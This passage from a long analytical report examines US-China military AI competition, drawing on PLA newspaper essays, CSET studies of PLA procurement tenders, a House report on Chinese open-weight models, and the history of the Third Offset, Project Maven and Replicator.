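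Lim saw a contradiction between this position and Xi's purges, which were removing the experienced commanders that *PLA Daily* called irreplaceable. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. That left only two of the commission's seven members, Xi and a career discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in the field. In Lim's view, the purges show that Xi distrusts human commanders, and he is turning to AI in the hope that machines can compensate. Xi hasn't publicly described AI as a substitute for generals, so this is an interpretation, but it explains why leaders might push a technology that their own newspaper warns about.

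Chinese military scholars also disagree about how much to automate. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should produce the best plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. Other scholars in the same journal wanted humans and machines to decide together, according to Internetua's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

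The PLA is probably confident about adopting AI but worried about using it. A newspaper would have little reason to warn soldiers about flattery from software they didn't have, and Liu reported that, according to the warning, generative AI was rapidly entering command, intelligence and wargaming. So an American analyst could fairly cite the warning as evidence that the PLA is adopting AI quickly, but not that it is about to slow down.

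### What American officials cited

The clearest link between a Chinese publication and an American institution is an essay that *PLA Daily* published in September 2025, the month of the parade. Its author, the military writer Chai Shan, argued that air warfare would "inevitably" become "intelligentized", the PLA's word for the use of AI throughout its operations. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, translated the essay and described it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". The June warning about flattery also appeared in *PLA Daily*, so if publication there makes an essay orthodox, that warning is orthodox too. In February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) presented Chai's essay as an "internal Chinese military report" whose contents had come to light, although *PLA Daily* had published it openly five months earlier.

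The same institute published a 113-page survey of Chinese air, missile and space forces in May. The Washington Times's account of it listed bomber patrols, aircraft carriers, missiles and space weapons as the reasons for concern, but not AI.

Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026 and the Trump administration submitted its 2027 budget request in April, so neither could have been a response to the August broadcast. Both came after the parade, but the strategy's argument for speed would apply to any capable rival and didn't depend on a particular Chinese weapon. The strategy treated military AI as a race and judged moving too slowly a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend.

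Senator Rounds's warning in December came after all the main displays except the airshow. Trevithick reported that Rounds told the Reagan forum China had built "literally their own version of a Joint Fires Network", an American project to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces. Rounds said the United States had been working on such a web "for a long, long time", so the Chinese network can't be the reason the American one exists. He also said Americans "knew it was happening" and were surprised only by the pace. As a member of the Intelligence Committee, he could have learned that from classified briefings rather than from Chinese state television.

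Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, spoke just before Rounds and did name a specific Chinese action, saying he was "surprised by the brazenness" of a test of what American officials believe is a space-based missile interceptor. That test wasn't about AI, and it had become public through a Reuters report, not a Chinese display.

| American statement or decision | Reason given | Connection to a Chinese disclosure |
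|---|---|---|
| Air Force think tank's translation, reported in February 2026 | Chai's essay in *PLA Daily* | Named, but the result was a translation |
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Danger of moving too slowly | Came after the parade |
| 2027 budget request, April 2026 | Rivalry with China, among other motives | Came after the parade |
| Paparo's remarks, December 2026 | Test of a space weapon | Named, but neither AI nor a deliberate display |
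| Rounds's remarks, December 2026 | AI in China's targeting networks | Came after the parade and the broadcast |

Semafor's report on the strike planner also mentioned that the United States had recently revealed drones to accompany crewed helicopters, and described a "growing race" to put AI into military systems. The two disclosures came close together, but Semafor didn't report that either caused the other, and developing a new aircraft takes far longer than a few weeks.

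This evidence doesn't rule out an influence on Washington. Repeated displays may have made members of Congress more willing to believe warnings they would otherwise have doubted, and officials seldom list everything that shaped their views. Stronger evidence of influence would be a budget document or testimony that named the parade or Deng's system as the reason for a program.

### Who gains from an impressive display

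People who believe the displays show real capabilities can point to steady progress. The GJ-11 appeared in a parade and later carried out a live-fire strike, and CCTV reported that the air force had used the strike planner for several kinds of task, not just one staged exercise. The variety of systems is also some evidence for their view, since the capabilities could all be unreal only if China were exaggerating about refueling, strike planning and battlefield intelligence at once.

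Skeptics have good reason to doubt the quality of this software. The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so even an honest Chinese general can't know how well the software would work against a capable enemy. Many people also have reasons to oversell it. Norinco and the drone makers want export orders, and after Xi's purges an officer would need courage to report that an "intelligent" system had failed. In his July speech, Xi called for rigorous testing under combat-like conditions, which may be a routine phrase or a sign that the leadership doubts some of the results reported to it.

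Americans who repeat the claims may have a financial interest in doing so. Horacio Rozanski, who runs the defense contractor Booz Allen, sat on the same panel as Rounds and warned that China could use advanced Nvidia chips in its weapons networks. Booz Allen specializes in AI, so it stands to gain if Congress spends more to keep ahead of China. That is a reason to check his claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Bloomberg found that at least seven university laboratories that support the PLA were trying to get Nvidia chips. American agencies also don't always choose the most alarming reading. The Air Force institute concluded in its May survey that China's rise as an air and space power was "neither linear nor without risk", citing corruption investigations and technical difficulty.

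A Chinese manufacturer wants its software to look formidable, and an American contractor that sells systems to counter it has little reason to disagree. The skeptics are right that nobody has shown how the strike planner performs against deception, but it probably works in large, well-prepared exercises. American planners would be wise to prepare for a PLA that can organize a big air attack quickly, without assuming that a real attack would go as smoothly as the one shown on television.

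A display that is too convincing could also hurt China by adding to the spiral of faster decisions that Scharre described. Rounds warned that AI in these networks was bringing the two countries close to a point where war could start "a lot more quickly".

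## Chinese procurement records read by American researchers

Beijing has less control over what foreigners learn from purchasing notices than over what it shows in parades and television programs, because PLA offices have to tell Chinese companies what they want to buy. American researchers have collected thousands of these notices, and in November 2026 two congressional committees used some of them to describe the PLA's interest in commercial language models. Researchers may have lost some of their sources because of such work. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American think-tank studies had helped persuade Beijing to restrict foreign access to Chinese databases.

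### From a tender to a working system

The PLA publishes tenders partly to find new suppliers. It opened a procurement website in part to help private companies enter the defense market, according to International Business Times' *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. Keeping every tender secret would hide the PLA's needs from foreigners, but it would also limit the PLA to the state-owned companies it already knows.

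A purchase can leave records at several stages, and later records are stronger evidence.

| Record | Reasonable conclusion | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Draft requirements, sent out for comment | An office is considering a purchase | Whether it will go ahead |
| Tender or request for quotations | The office wants a system with these features | Whether anyone can build it |
| Award notice | A named supplier won the contract | Whether the supplier delivered, and whether the product works |
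| Report of a unit training with the system | The unit has it | How it performs against an enemy |

If a PLA office requests software that recognizes missile trucks under trees, the tender alone doesn't show whether China already has that capability. Militaries often ask for things they can't yet do, so an analyst who counts the request as a Chinese capability may be counting something China lacks. But the office might also be replacing software that works well.

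### What CSET found in 9,000 requests

*China's Military AI Wish List*, published by CSET in February 2026, draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA issued between January 2023 and December 2024. Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul used a list of keywords and a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick these requests out of a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated them. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, referring to the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later studies.

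The total is less reliable than the individual documents. CSET counted a request as AI-related if it might involve collecting or labeling data, or hardware that could run AI, so many of the 9,000 may have little to do with AI itself. Automated sorting also makes mistakes. In a hypothetical set of 50,000 notices, 5,000 of them about AI, software that found all 5,000 and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would return 7,250 results, of which 2,250 would be false. CSET didn't try to count requests by task or technique, because many were too vague or covered several at once.

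Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking objects, which is closer to Wang's ship-counting software than to Deng's strike planner. One request, however, was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA repeatedly asked for help detecting submarines, an area in which the United States has an advantage. It also wanted algorithms to work out satellites' orbits. CSET cautioned that the Chinese word for "target" in some of the space requests may mean only an object to be detected, the same ambiguity that surrounds the Air Target Agent System.

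Some requests were surprisingly frank. One called for a library of fake video, audio and images, drawn from material in at least ten languages, with tools for replacing people's faces. Another involved testing encryption methods, apparently including one that Japan's government used until 2013. CSET suspected that the PLA wanted to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

CSET found no requests for major weapons. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the PLA was experimenting without expecting every project to succeed. The study doesn't establish that any requested system reached a unit or worked.

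Award notices get somewhat closer to that. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. Of the 1,560 organizations that won them, 338 won more than once. The other 78 percent won only once, which fits the idea of widespread experiments, although state-owned enterprises and research institutions with old ties to the PLA still led the field. One purchase can produce both an announcement of intent and a tender, and some awards may never become public, so the ratio of awards to requests, about a third, is not the success rate of PLA projects.

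In late 2022, a PLA signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a construction contract worth about $354,000 that included four Nvidia workstations, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Even when a contract was awarded, the records don't show whether export-controlled equipment of this kind ever reached the military.

### The House report on DeepSeek, Qwen and other models

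On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The report is mostly about American companies that use these models (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026), but the committees also examined PLA purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of them.

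| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for a military office network, adaptable for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Tools for developing software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| July 2, 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
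| July 10, 2026 | A model for a cyber range, where personnel practice on computer systems | DeepSeek |

The July 10 notice is the most alarming, because it called for the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Those phrases could refer to training PLA hackers or to giving PLA defenders a realistic opponent to practice against. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The January notice is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because it sought servers to support development work with the two models, which is well short of using them to advise commanders. The May document was only a request for comments.

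Together, the notices are good evidence that PLA offices want commercial language models for many kinds of work and want to run them on their own networks. DeepSeek can't alter or withdraw a copy of its model that a PLA unit has downloaded onto an isolated network, so that unit needn't share the Pentagon's worry about Anthropic changing Claude.

A tender that names DeepSeek isn't evidence that the company is helping the PLA, because users can run some Chinese models without dealing with the developer. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States for customer support, and told investigators that it had not paid a Chinese model developer or signed an agreement with one. The committees separately alleged that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August. They had "moderate confidence"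 that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

A freely available model may already be powerful enough for the PLA's purposes. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits by itself. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

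The two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, want Washington to go beyond its existing restrictions on DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered DeepSeek off civilian agencies' systems in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The chairmen would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also proposed a standard that would let buyers identify the model inside a product sold under another name, penalties for copying American models' capabilities, and support for a competitive American open-weight alternative. These measures might reduce American dependence on China, but none would stop a PLA office from downloading DeepSeek.

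Chip controls are more directly relevant to the PLA, and procurement records are now used as evidence in the debate over them. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Secretary in January that Nvidia had given technical support to DeepSeek, whose model the PLA then procured. In April, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET's McFaul and Bresnick, argued for tighter controls just before a House committee took up a package of bills on the subject. The *Wish List* had used the same body of documents to recommend talks with Beijing about decision-support systems as well, but a Chinese official would probably notice the chip controls first.

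### Did think-tank reports close Chinese databases?

CSET learned in March 2023 that its access to China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a huge academic database, would change. In May the Wall Street Journal, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that American studies based on public Chinese data had alarmed senior Chinese officials, especially studies on subjects such as cooperation between the military and private organizations. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* summarized the Journal as saying the studies were "at least in part" responsible for the restrictions. The Journal named CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CSET's response, *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, confirmed the lost access but offered no evidence of its own about Beijing's motives.

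The restrictions covered much more than military research. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reported that CNKI's foreign users had lost access to theses, conference proceedings, census data and statistical yearbooks. Qichacha, a database of company records, began requiring a Chinese phone number, and a similar service, Tianyancha, worked only for users in mainland China. Some foreign users also lost access to Wind, a financial data provider.

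Data-security law is the main alternative explanation for the restrictions. China passed its Data Security Law in 2021, and in September 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began reviewing large exports of data. The regulator publicly cited cybersecurity reviews as the reason for the limits on CNKI. On this account, the databases would have closed to foreigners even if CSET had published nothing. But the law gave officials broad discretion, so they still needed some reason to act against these databases in particular, and the think-tank reports could have been that reason.

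Chinese officials were worried about foreign readers before CSET opened in 2019. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) cites a 2018 analysis on the website of China's state-secrets agency, which warned that foreign intelligence services, militaries and even companies were mining public data. In 2022 China's cabinet told government offices to prevent leaks through "data aggregation", in which someone works out a secret by combining harmless facts. CSET does much the same with tenders, so the Journal's account is believable. But the Data Security Law, the export reviews and the cabinet's instruction all came after CSET opened, so American studies could have influenced them too.

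Foreign research on other subjects had also embarrassed Beijing. Indian scientists had used a 2013 master's thesis from CNKI in a paper on the origins of COVID-19, and foreign researchers had used local census reports as evidence of abuses in Xinjiang. These embarrassments explain why Beijing closed access to theses and census data at least as well as a worry about military AI does. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, by the German research institute MERICS, dates the decline in openness to well before 2023. The share of cabinet policy documents that the government published peaked at 88 percent in 2015 and fell to 68 percent by 2022. MERICS considered geopolitical tension a principal cause, along with privacy rules and poor internet connections.

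The PLA went on publishing thousands of procurement requests in 2023 and 2024, after the Journal's story, even though a tender for submarine-detection software reveals more than most master's theses. This is the best argument against giving the think tanks too much credit for China's restrictions. The internet regulator may have had little say over military purchasing, or the PLA may have wanted suppliers more than secrecy. American studies may well have influenced some of the restrictions, but Beijing had enough other reasons that it would probably have closed many of these sources anyway.

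### What foreigners can still read

In November 2025, Brussee tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries and regions. Of these sites, 91 percent loaded normally from Shanghai, but slightly less than half did from most places outside China.

Most of these failures were probably not deliberate. About 39 percent of requests from the United States timed out, apparently mainly because of bottlenecks inside China. Clear blocking affected 1,125 sites, or 8.3 percent, but Brussee estimated that the true number could be about 1,420, since some sites that timed out may also block foreigners. Blocking varied by province. Anhui has done it consistently since October 2022, while Jiangxi tried it in early 2025 and then reopened its provincial sites. Local officials can fail an inspection if their website leaks a secret, but nobody tests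 whether it loads abroad, so cautious officials have little reason to let foreigners in.

More sites may have closed to foreign users since then. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026) reported in June that people in many places abroad could no longer open the websites of the Communist Party's main school for officials or of three ministries, including the housing ministry. Li writes for The Epoch Times, which fiercely opposes the party, and the article relies on critics who share that opposition for its account of Beijing's motives.

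The evidence on access to Chinese military procurement records is mixed. The requests that CSET studied are no longer online, though notices may simply come down once bidding ends. The House committees obtained requests dated as late as July 2026, so either the PLA still posts them where Americans can find them or the committees had another source. Brussee notes that the United States restricts access too, with various government and military websites blocking visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong.

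### How exposure makes later estimates worse

If a government closes a source in response to exposure, researchers can lose more than the number of missing documents suggests, because officials choose which ones to remove.

Suppose the PLA awards 1,000 AI contracts in a year and publishes them all, and researchers count 200 for targeting. The next year it awards another 1,000 but publishes only 500, of which 50 are for targeting. If officials withheld contracts at random, 100 would be a good estimate of the true number of targeting contracts. If they withheld the sensitive ones, the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 550. A reader who saw only the drop in published contracts might wrongly conclude that the PLA was losing interest in AI targeting.

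Researchers expected worse information to fill the gaps. CSET's Tessa Baker told The China Project that lost access could lead to "exaggerated perceptions" of Chinese technology, based on hearsay and anecdotes. In *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023), the head of research at CNAS argued that the restrictions made both countries less safe. Both organizations depend on Chinese data, so they would object to losing it. But Beijing does have something to lose if American planners assume the worst about programs they can no longer see, and it may have judged the risk worth taking.

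Researchers could protect their sources by publishing less. Mark Witzke of the Rhodium Group, a research firm, thought they shouldn't hold back, because someone would use open data eventually. As a compromise, CSET quoted PLA requests in the *Wish List* but left out references to the individual documents, saying they were sensitive and no longer online. Readers can contact the researchers with questions, but they can't check the quoted requests themselves.

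## American announcements from 2014 to 2023 and China's response

Between 2014 and 2023, the Pentagon announced three efforts to bring AI and uncrewed systems into its forces: the Third Offset Strategy, Project Maven and Replicator. Over the same years, China adopted a national AI plan and made AI a goal of its military modernization. Chinese writers cited American programs among the reasons for these steps, so this period offers the best evidence that one side's disclosures made the other speed up. But they were also impressed by a computer program that plays the board game Go, and some of China's plans were older than the American announcements.

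### The Third Offset Strategy

In November 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned the Reagan National Defense Forum that the Pentagon's technological advantage was eroding. He announced a search for breakthroughs in robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and 3D printing, according to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014).

Officials called the thinking behind this the Third Offset Strategy. To "offset" a rival is to make up for its strengths with a different advantage. The United States had offset larger Soviet armies with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and with precision-guided weapons and stealth from the 1970s. The third technology was less clear. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) found that some leaders of the effort didn't mind which technologies it used, while Robert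 Work, the deputy secretary who did most to promote it, usually named AI.

Work explained his version at the same forum a year later. According to the transcript, the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* (2015), he wanted five things connected by one network:

- learning machines that react to missiles or cyberattacks faster than people can
- software that helps commanders make better decisions
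- wearable electronics and other aids for soldiers
- crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together
- autonomous weapons

He preferred teams of people and machines to machines alone, and he illustrated why with a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs using three personal computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers.

He wouldn't name any investments. He told a reporter that month that the next budget would show some of what the Pentagon was investing in, but that other investments would stay secret, as stealth aircraft once had (Breaking Defense's *We’ll Unveil Third Offset Details In FY17 Budget, Except The Black Part* (2015)). He also complained that federal rules would force him to hold open meetings if he brought in industry experts as advisers, saying, "We don't want our adversaries knowing the way we're thinking."

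Work spoke publicly partly to deter Russia and China. Pellerin (2016), in *Offset strategy depends on deterring great powers, Work says*, reported that deterring them was the strategy's entire focus. But Work also needed Congress to fund the strategy and technology companies to take part. By then most innovation came from commercial firms, and as Gentile and colleagues noted, Silicon Valley was not particularly interested in selling to the military. People inside the Pentagon also needed persuading, because in 2014 the idea that China was a strategic competitor was still "somewhat heretical" there.

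Work expected China and Russia to copy him. He hoped for a lead of five to ten years, and then another lead in something else. He didn't worry about "fast followers" because they would still be behind. He also argued that an authoritarian rival forced to adopt American methods would have to change its military, and eventually its society, in ways that made war less likely. His prediction about society looks wrong so far, since the PLA has adopted a good deal of AI while Xi has tightened his personal control over its commanders.

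### Project Maven

Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed the memo that created Project Maven on April 26, 2017. American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so he ordered a small team to build software that would find and label objects in it, starting with footage from the war against the Islamic State. He wrote that the Pentagon had to use AI better to keep its advantage over increasingly capable competitors, and to move much faster. That July the project's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, told an audience, "We are in an AI arms race", though he was talking about competition among internet companies.

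The Pentagon didn't name Project Maven's suppliers. In March 2018 the website Gizmodo reported that Google was one of them. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. Foreign readers learned Maven's purpose from an official memo, but they learned the name of its best-known supplier from a leak. They later learned in much the same way about Claude's role in the Maven Smart System, the wartime software that grew out of the project.

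Maven would have been hard to keep entirely secret because it needed commercial engineers, many of whom had no security clearance, and recruiting them required explaining what the project was for. It was a modest signal to Beijing, since software that spots trucks in drone video over Iraq reveals little about a war in the Pacific.

### What Chinese writers gave as their reasons

In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) explained to a congressional commission that the PLA's modernization has three stages. The first is mechanization, which means fielding modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. The second is informatization, which means linking them through networks. The last is "intelligentization", or the broad adoption of AI. In 2020 China decided to pursue all three at once, with a goal for 2027.

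The best-known early study of this doctrine's origins is Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, published by CNAS in November 2017 and based on PLA journals and newspapers. Kania concluded that the PLA's close study of American military programs had influenced its early thinking about AI, but that it might well take a different path. The title refers to a Chinese military scholar's idea that combat could reach a "singularity", a point where people can no longer keep up with the speed of machine decisions. Work had put people at the center of his version, so if the PLA was copying him, it was doing so only loosely.

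Kania also found that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, had made a strong impression. Within weeks of AlphaGo beating a human champion in March 2016, the journal *China Military Science* published an account of a workshop on what the match meant for "intelligentized" command. Liu Guozhi, the general who ran the armed forces' science and technology commission, gave a more general reason for haste, warning that whoever didn't disrupt others with new technology would be disrupted.

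China's official documents mostly cite technology and foreign competition as reasons for pursuing AI. The State Council's national AI plan of July 2017 called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said that the major developed countries were making it a national strategy, but it didn't single out the Third Offset. The plan is mainly about the economy and has only short passages on military use. Its target is to make China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. The 2019 defense white paper did name the United States, accusing it of pursuing technological innovation for the sake of "absolute military superiority", and said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

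These statements are good evidence that Chinese officials followed American programs. They are weaker evidence that those programs caused China's response, because a Chinese general who wants money for AI has the same reason to cite the Pentagon's efforts as Work had to cite the PLA's.

Stokes described two other motives that don't depend on American speeches. The PLA thinks that the networks that make American forces powerful also make them vulnerable, and it plans to attack the links in those networks. It wants AI to find those links during a battle because people can't process enough data quickly enough. Chinese planners could learn how American forces fought by watching American wars, starting with the Gulf War in 1991. Chinese experts also fear that American AI could one day track China's mobile nuclear missiles. They fear the capability itself, and silence from the Pentagon might have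 made that fear worse.

### AlphaGo and the order of events

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which learned Go from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea four games to one, years earlier than many experts had expected, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, China's top player, three to nothing. Chinese writers have long compared Go, a game of territory and encirclement, to military strategy. AlphaGo had found strong moves that professionals would not have considered, and an officer could easily imagine a machine doing the same when planning a campaign.

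Go is a poor comparison for war in one respect, because both players see the whole board and the rules never change, while a commander sees only part of the battlefield and faces an enemy who is trying to deceive. The comparison still seems to have persuaded people.

AlphaGo was a civilian project, and no government staged its matches as a military signal. If it influenced the PLA more than the Third Offset did, greater secrecy at the Pentagon would have made little difference. The dates help show which events could have caused which.

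| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | The Chinese stealth drone that became the GJ-11 makes its first flight |
| November 2014 | Hagel announces the initiative behind the Third Offset |
| May 2015 | A Chinese defense white paper describes smart and uncrewed weapons as increasingly sophisticated |
| July 2015 | China's State Council lists AI among the priorities of an internet plan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
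| February 2017 | China's science ministry adds AI to its list of major national projects |
| April 2017 | Work launches Project Maven |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan |
| October 2017 | Xi calls for faster development of military "intelligentization" |

Maven can't have prompted the national AI plan. Beijing had made AI a major project two months before Work signed his memo, and the twelve weeks between April and July were too short to write a plan of that size. Ke Jie's defeat came after the memo, so it can't have prompted the plan either. AlphaGo's first victory could have sped up the plan, but it can't explain why AI was already a government priority in 2015.

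The Third Offset came early enough to influence everything in the table after 2014, but Chinese work on combat drones and Chinese commercial AI research were already well under way. The Obama White House published two reports on AI in October 2016. These civilian documents are a more likely model for a mainly economic plan than Work's remarks about robots and missiles.

Without the American announcements, China would very probably still have produced a national AI plan and a large fleet of drones, but the PLA's doctrine might have been different. Work had given Chinese theorists an official American argument that AI would decide the next era of warfare. Without it, they might have needed another year or two to persuade their own leaders, and they might have focused more on individual weapons and less on networks of people and machines. These are guesses, since nobody outside the PLA has seen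 the internal papers that could confirm them or rule them out.

"Match" is still the best description of China's response, if the term covers what a rival can do as well as what it announces. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, described intelligentization as essential to the PLA's ambition of equaling or exceeding the American military by mid-century. China could have that ambition without an American speech to prompt it.

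Gentile and colleagues judged the Third Offset a success inside the Pentagon because the 2018 National Defense Strategy adopted many of its ideas, but they thought it was too early to say whether the initiative had offset Chinese and Russian capabilities.

### Replicator

By 2023 the United States was responding to China instead. On August 28, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator as a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. She promised to counter the PLA's mass "with mass of our own" (Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*). The Pentagon planned to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months that would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Analysts quoted in Lau's *Is US replicating what China’s been doing for a decade* thought Replicator resembled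 what China had already been doing.

Hicks gave a second speech nine days later but described the systems only in general terms. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) reports that she asked listeners to imagine solar-powered pods of sensors floating at sea, ground vehicles that carry supplies, and satellites launched scores at a time. Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Congress that autumn that officials had said little beyond wanting thousands of uncrewed systems in two years.

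The details were missing partly because they didn't exist yet. In their insiders' history, *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) recalled that Hicks announced Replicator before anyone had chosen the systems and approved the first group only in December. For almost four months, there was no secret list of Replicator weapons for Chinese spies to find.

Hicks and Sherman, her speechwriter, gave several reasons for going public. They wanted to deter China, and intelligence experts helped choose wording with the PLA in mind. They also hoped to rally companies, Congress and the Pentagon's own staff. They kept the plan from most of the Pentagon before the announcement because they feared that colleagues would weaken it if they heard about it early. Once Hicks had publicly promised thousands of systems, it was hard for anyone to quietly reduce the number.

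After the selection, the Pentagon hid the details more deliberately. It wrote a classification guide for Replicator and did not name suppliers until it had checked their defenses against hackers. It agreed with Congress not to reveal which budget lines held the money, because those would show which kinds of drone it was buying first. The 2024 spending law mentioned only "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, which the Pentagon and Congress knew was lower than the true amount. In March 2024 Hicks disclosed a total of about $1 billion over two years, and in May the Pentagon named one of the several systems it had chosen.

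### Scorn and study in China

On August 31, 2023, days after Replicator was announced, a military program on the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a presenter standing beside a hologram of Hicks in a virtual room overlooking the Pentagon. A year later, CCTV marked the anniversary with a half-hour special on the Replicator "conspiracy". Other Chinese commentary that Hicks and Sherman collected called the plan "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy".

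Chinese officials were ruder about Hellscape, an American idea for filling the Taiwan Strait with drones during a Chinese invasion. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) quotes a spokesman for China's defense ministry as saying that its advocates "should prepare to burn in hell". Easton found that many Chinese military experts were more respectful and considered large numbers of cheap drones a key to future war. Some suspected that the Americans also wanted to weaken China's will to attack Taiwan and draw China into spending heavily on defenses.

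These experts suggested several responses, including laser weapons for ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. The PLA displayed a large naval laser, the LY-1, in its September 2025 parade, but it may not have been a response to Replicator. Such a weapon takes years to develop and would be useful against any country's drones, and the war in Ukraine had by then made navies worry about cheap drones. Chinese experts clearly studied Replicator, but there is no good public evidence that it changed what the PLA buys.

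### What became of the program

The first Replicator systems reached American forces in the late spring of 2024. By November of that year the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to over 30, most of which weren't traditional defense suppliers. A former official said that when he left in June 2025, "hundreds" of systems had arrived and thousands more were on order. Hicks and Sherman, who left government in January 2025, couldn't say whether the program met its August 2025 deadline for "multiple thousands."

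The Trump administration then divided the work. In August 2025 Hegseth moved Replicator's second phase, which bought defenses against small drones, to a new task force called JIATF 401. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the original effort had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command, and cited delays as one reason. Most of that group's very large 2027 budget request is still unfunded, but Congress had already added substantial money in the budget law it passed in July 2025. Hicks and Sherman estimated that the law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding what Replicator had begun, although no official document gives such a figure.

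In December 2025, Admiral Paparo, the Pacific commander, said that Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were practicing with it in secure places. He has a clear interest in saying so, and he gave no numbers.

### Did the secrecy help deterrence?

Hicks and Sherman wanted China to know that the drones were coming, but not which ones. This is close to what Green and Long would recommend, and it may have denied the PLA some specific countermeasures. The responses that Easton's experts proposed would work against almost any drone. An engineer who knew a particular drone's radio frequencies or navigation system could propose something cheaper and more precise.

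The secrecy also caused problems at home. Reporters called the program "secretive", which drew more attention to it, and company executives complained anonymously that it was confusing. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, wanted to announce more systems than its superiors allowed. Hicks and Sherman now think that revealing the total cost and the source of the money sooner might have prevented some of the criticism.

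The more serious problem for deterrence was credibility. Easton infers from the Chinese reaction that the party's leaders find the ideas disquieting but probably aren't convinced that the Americans have carried them out. A count of working drones might have changed that, whereas more detail about how the drones work would not have, and the PLA would have learned very little from a count about how to defeat them.

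The Pentagon may have withheld the count because it was disappointing. By the logic of unraveling, a Chinese analyst would infer from the silence that the Pentagon had missed its target, and the former official's figure of "hundreds" would support that inference. The analyst could be wrong, since the Pentagon may have withheld the number only because it was already keeping other details of the systems secret. But a government that wants to deter with a large force can't expect to gain much by hiding the force's size.

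## Agreements between the two presidents from 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have so far announced shared limits on military AI mostly at meetings between their presidents. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. According to the US Treasury secretary, they also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. None of these agreements is a treaty or provides for verification.

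### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

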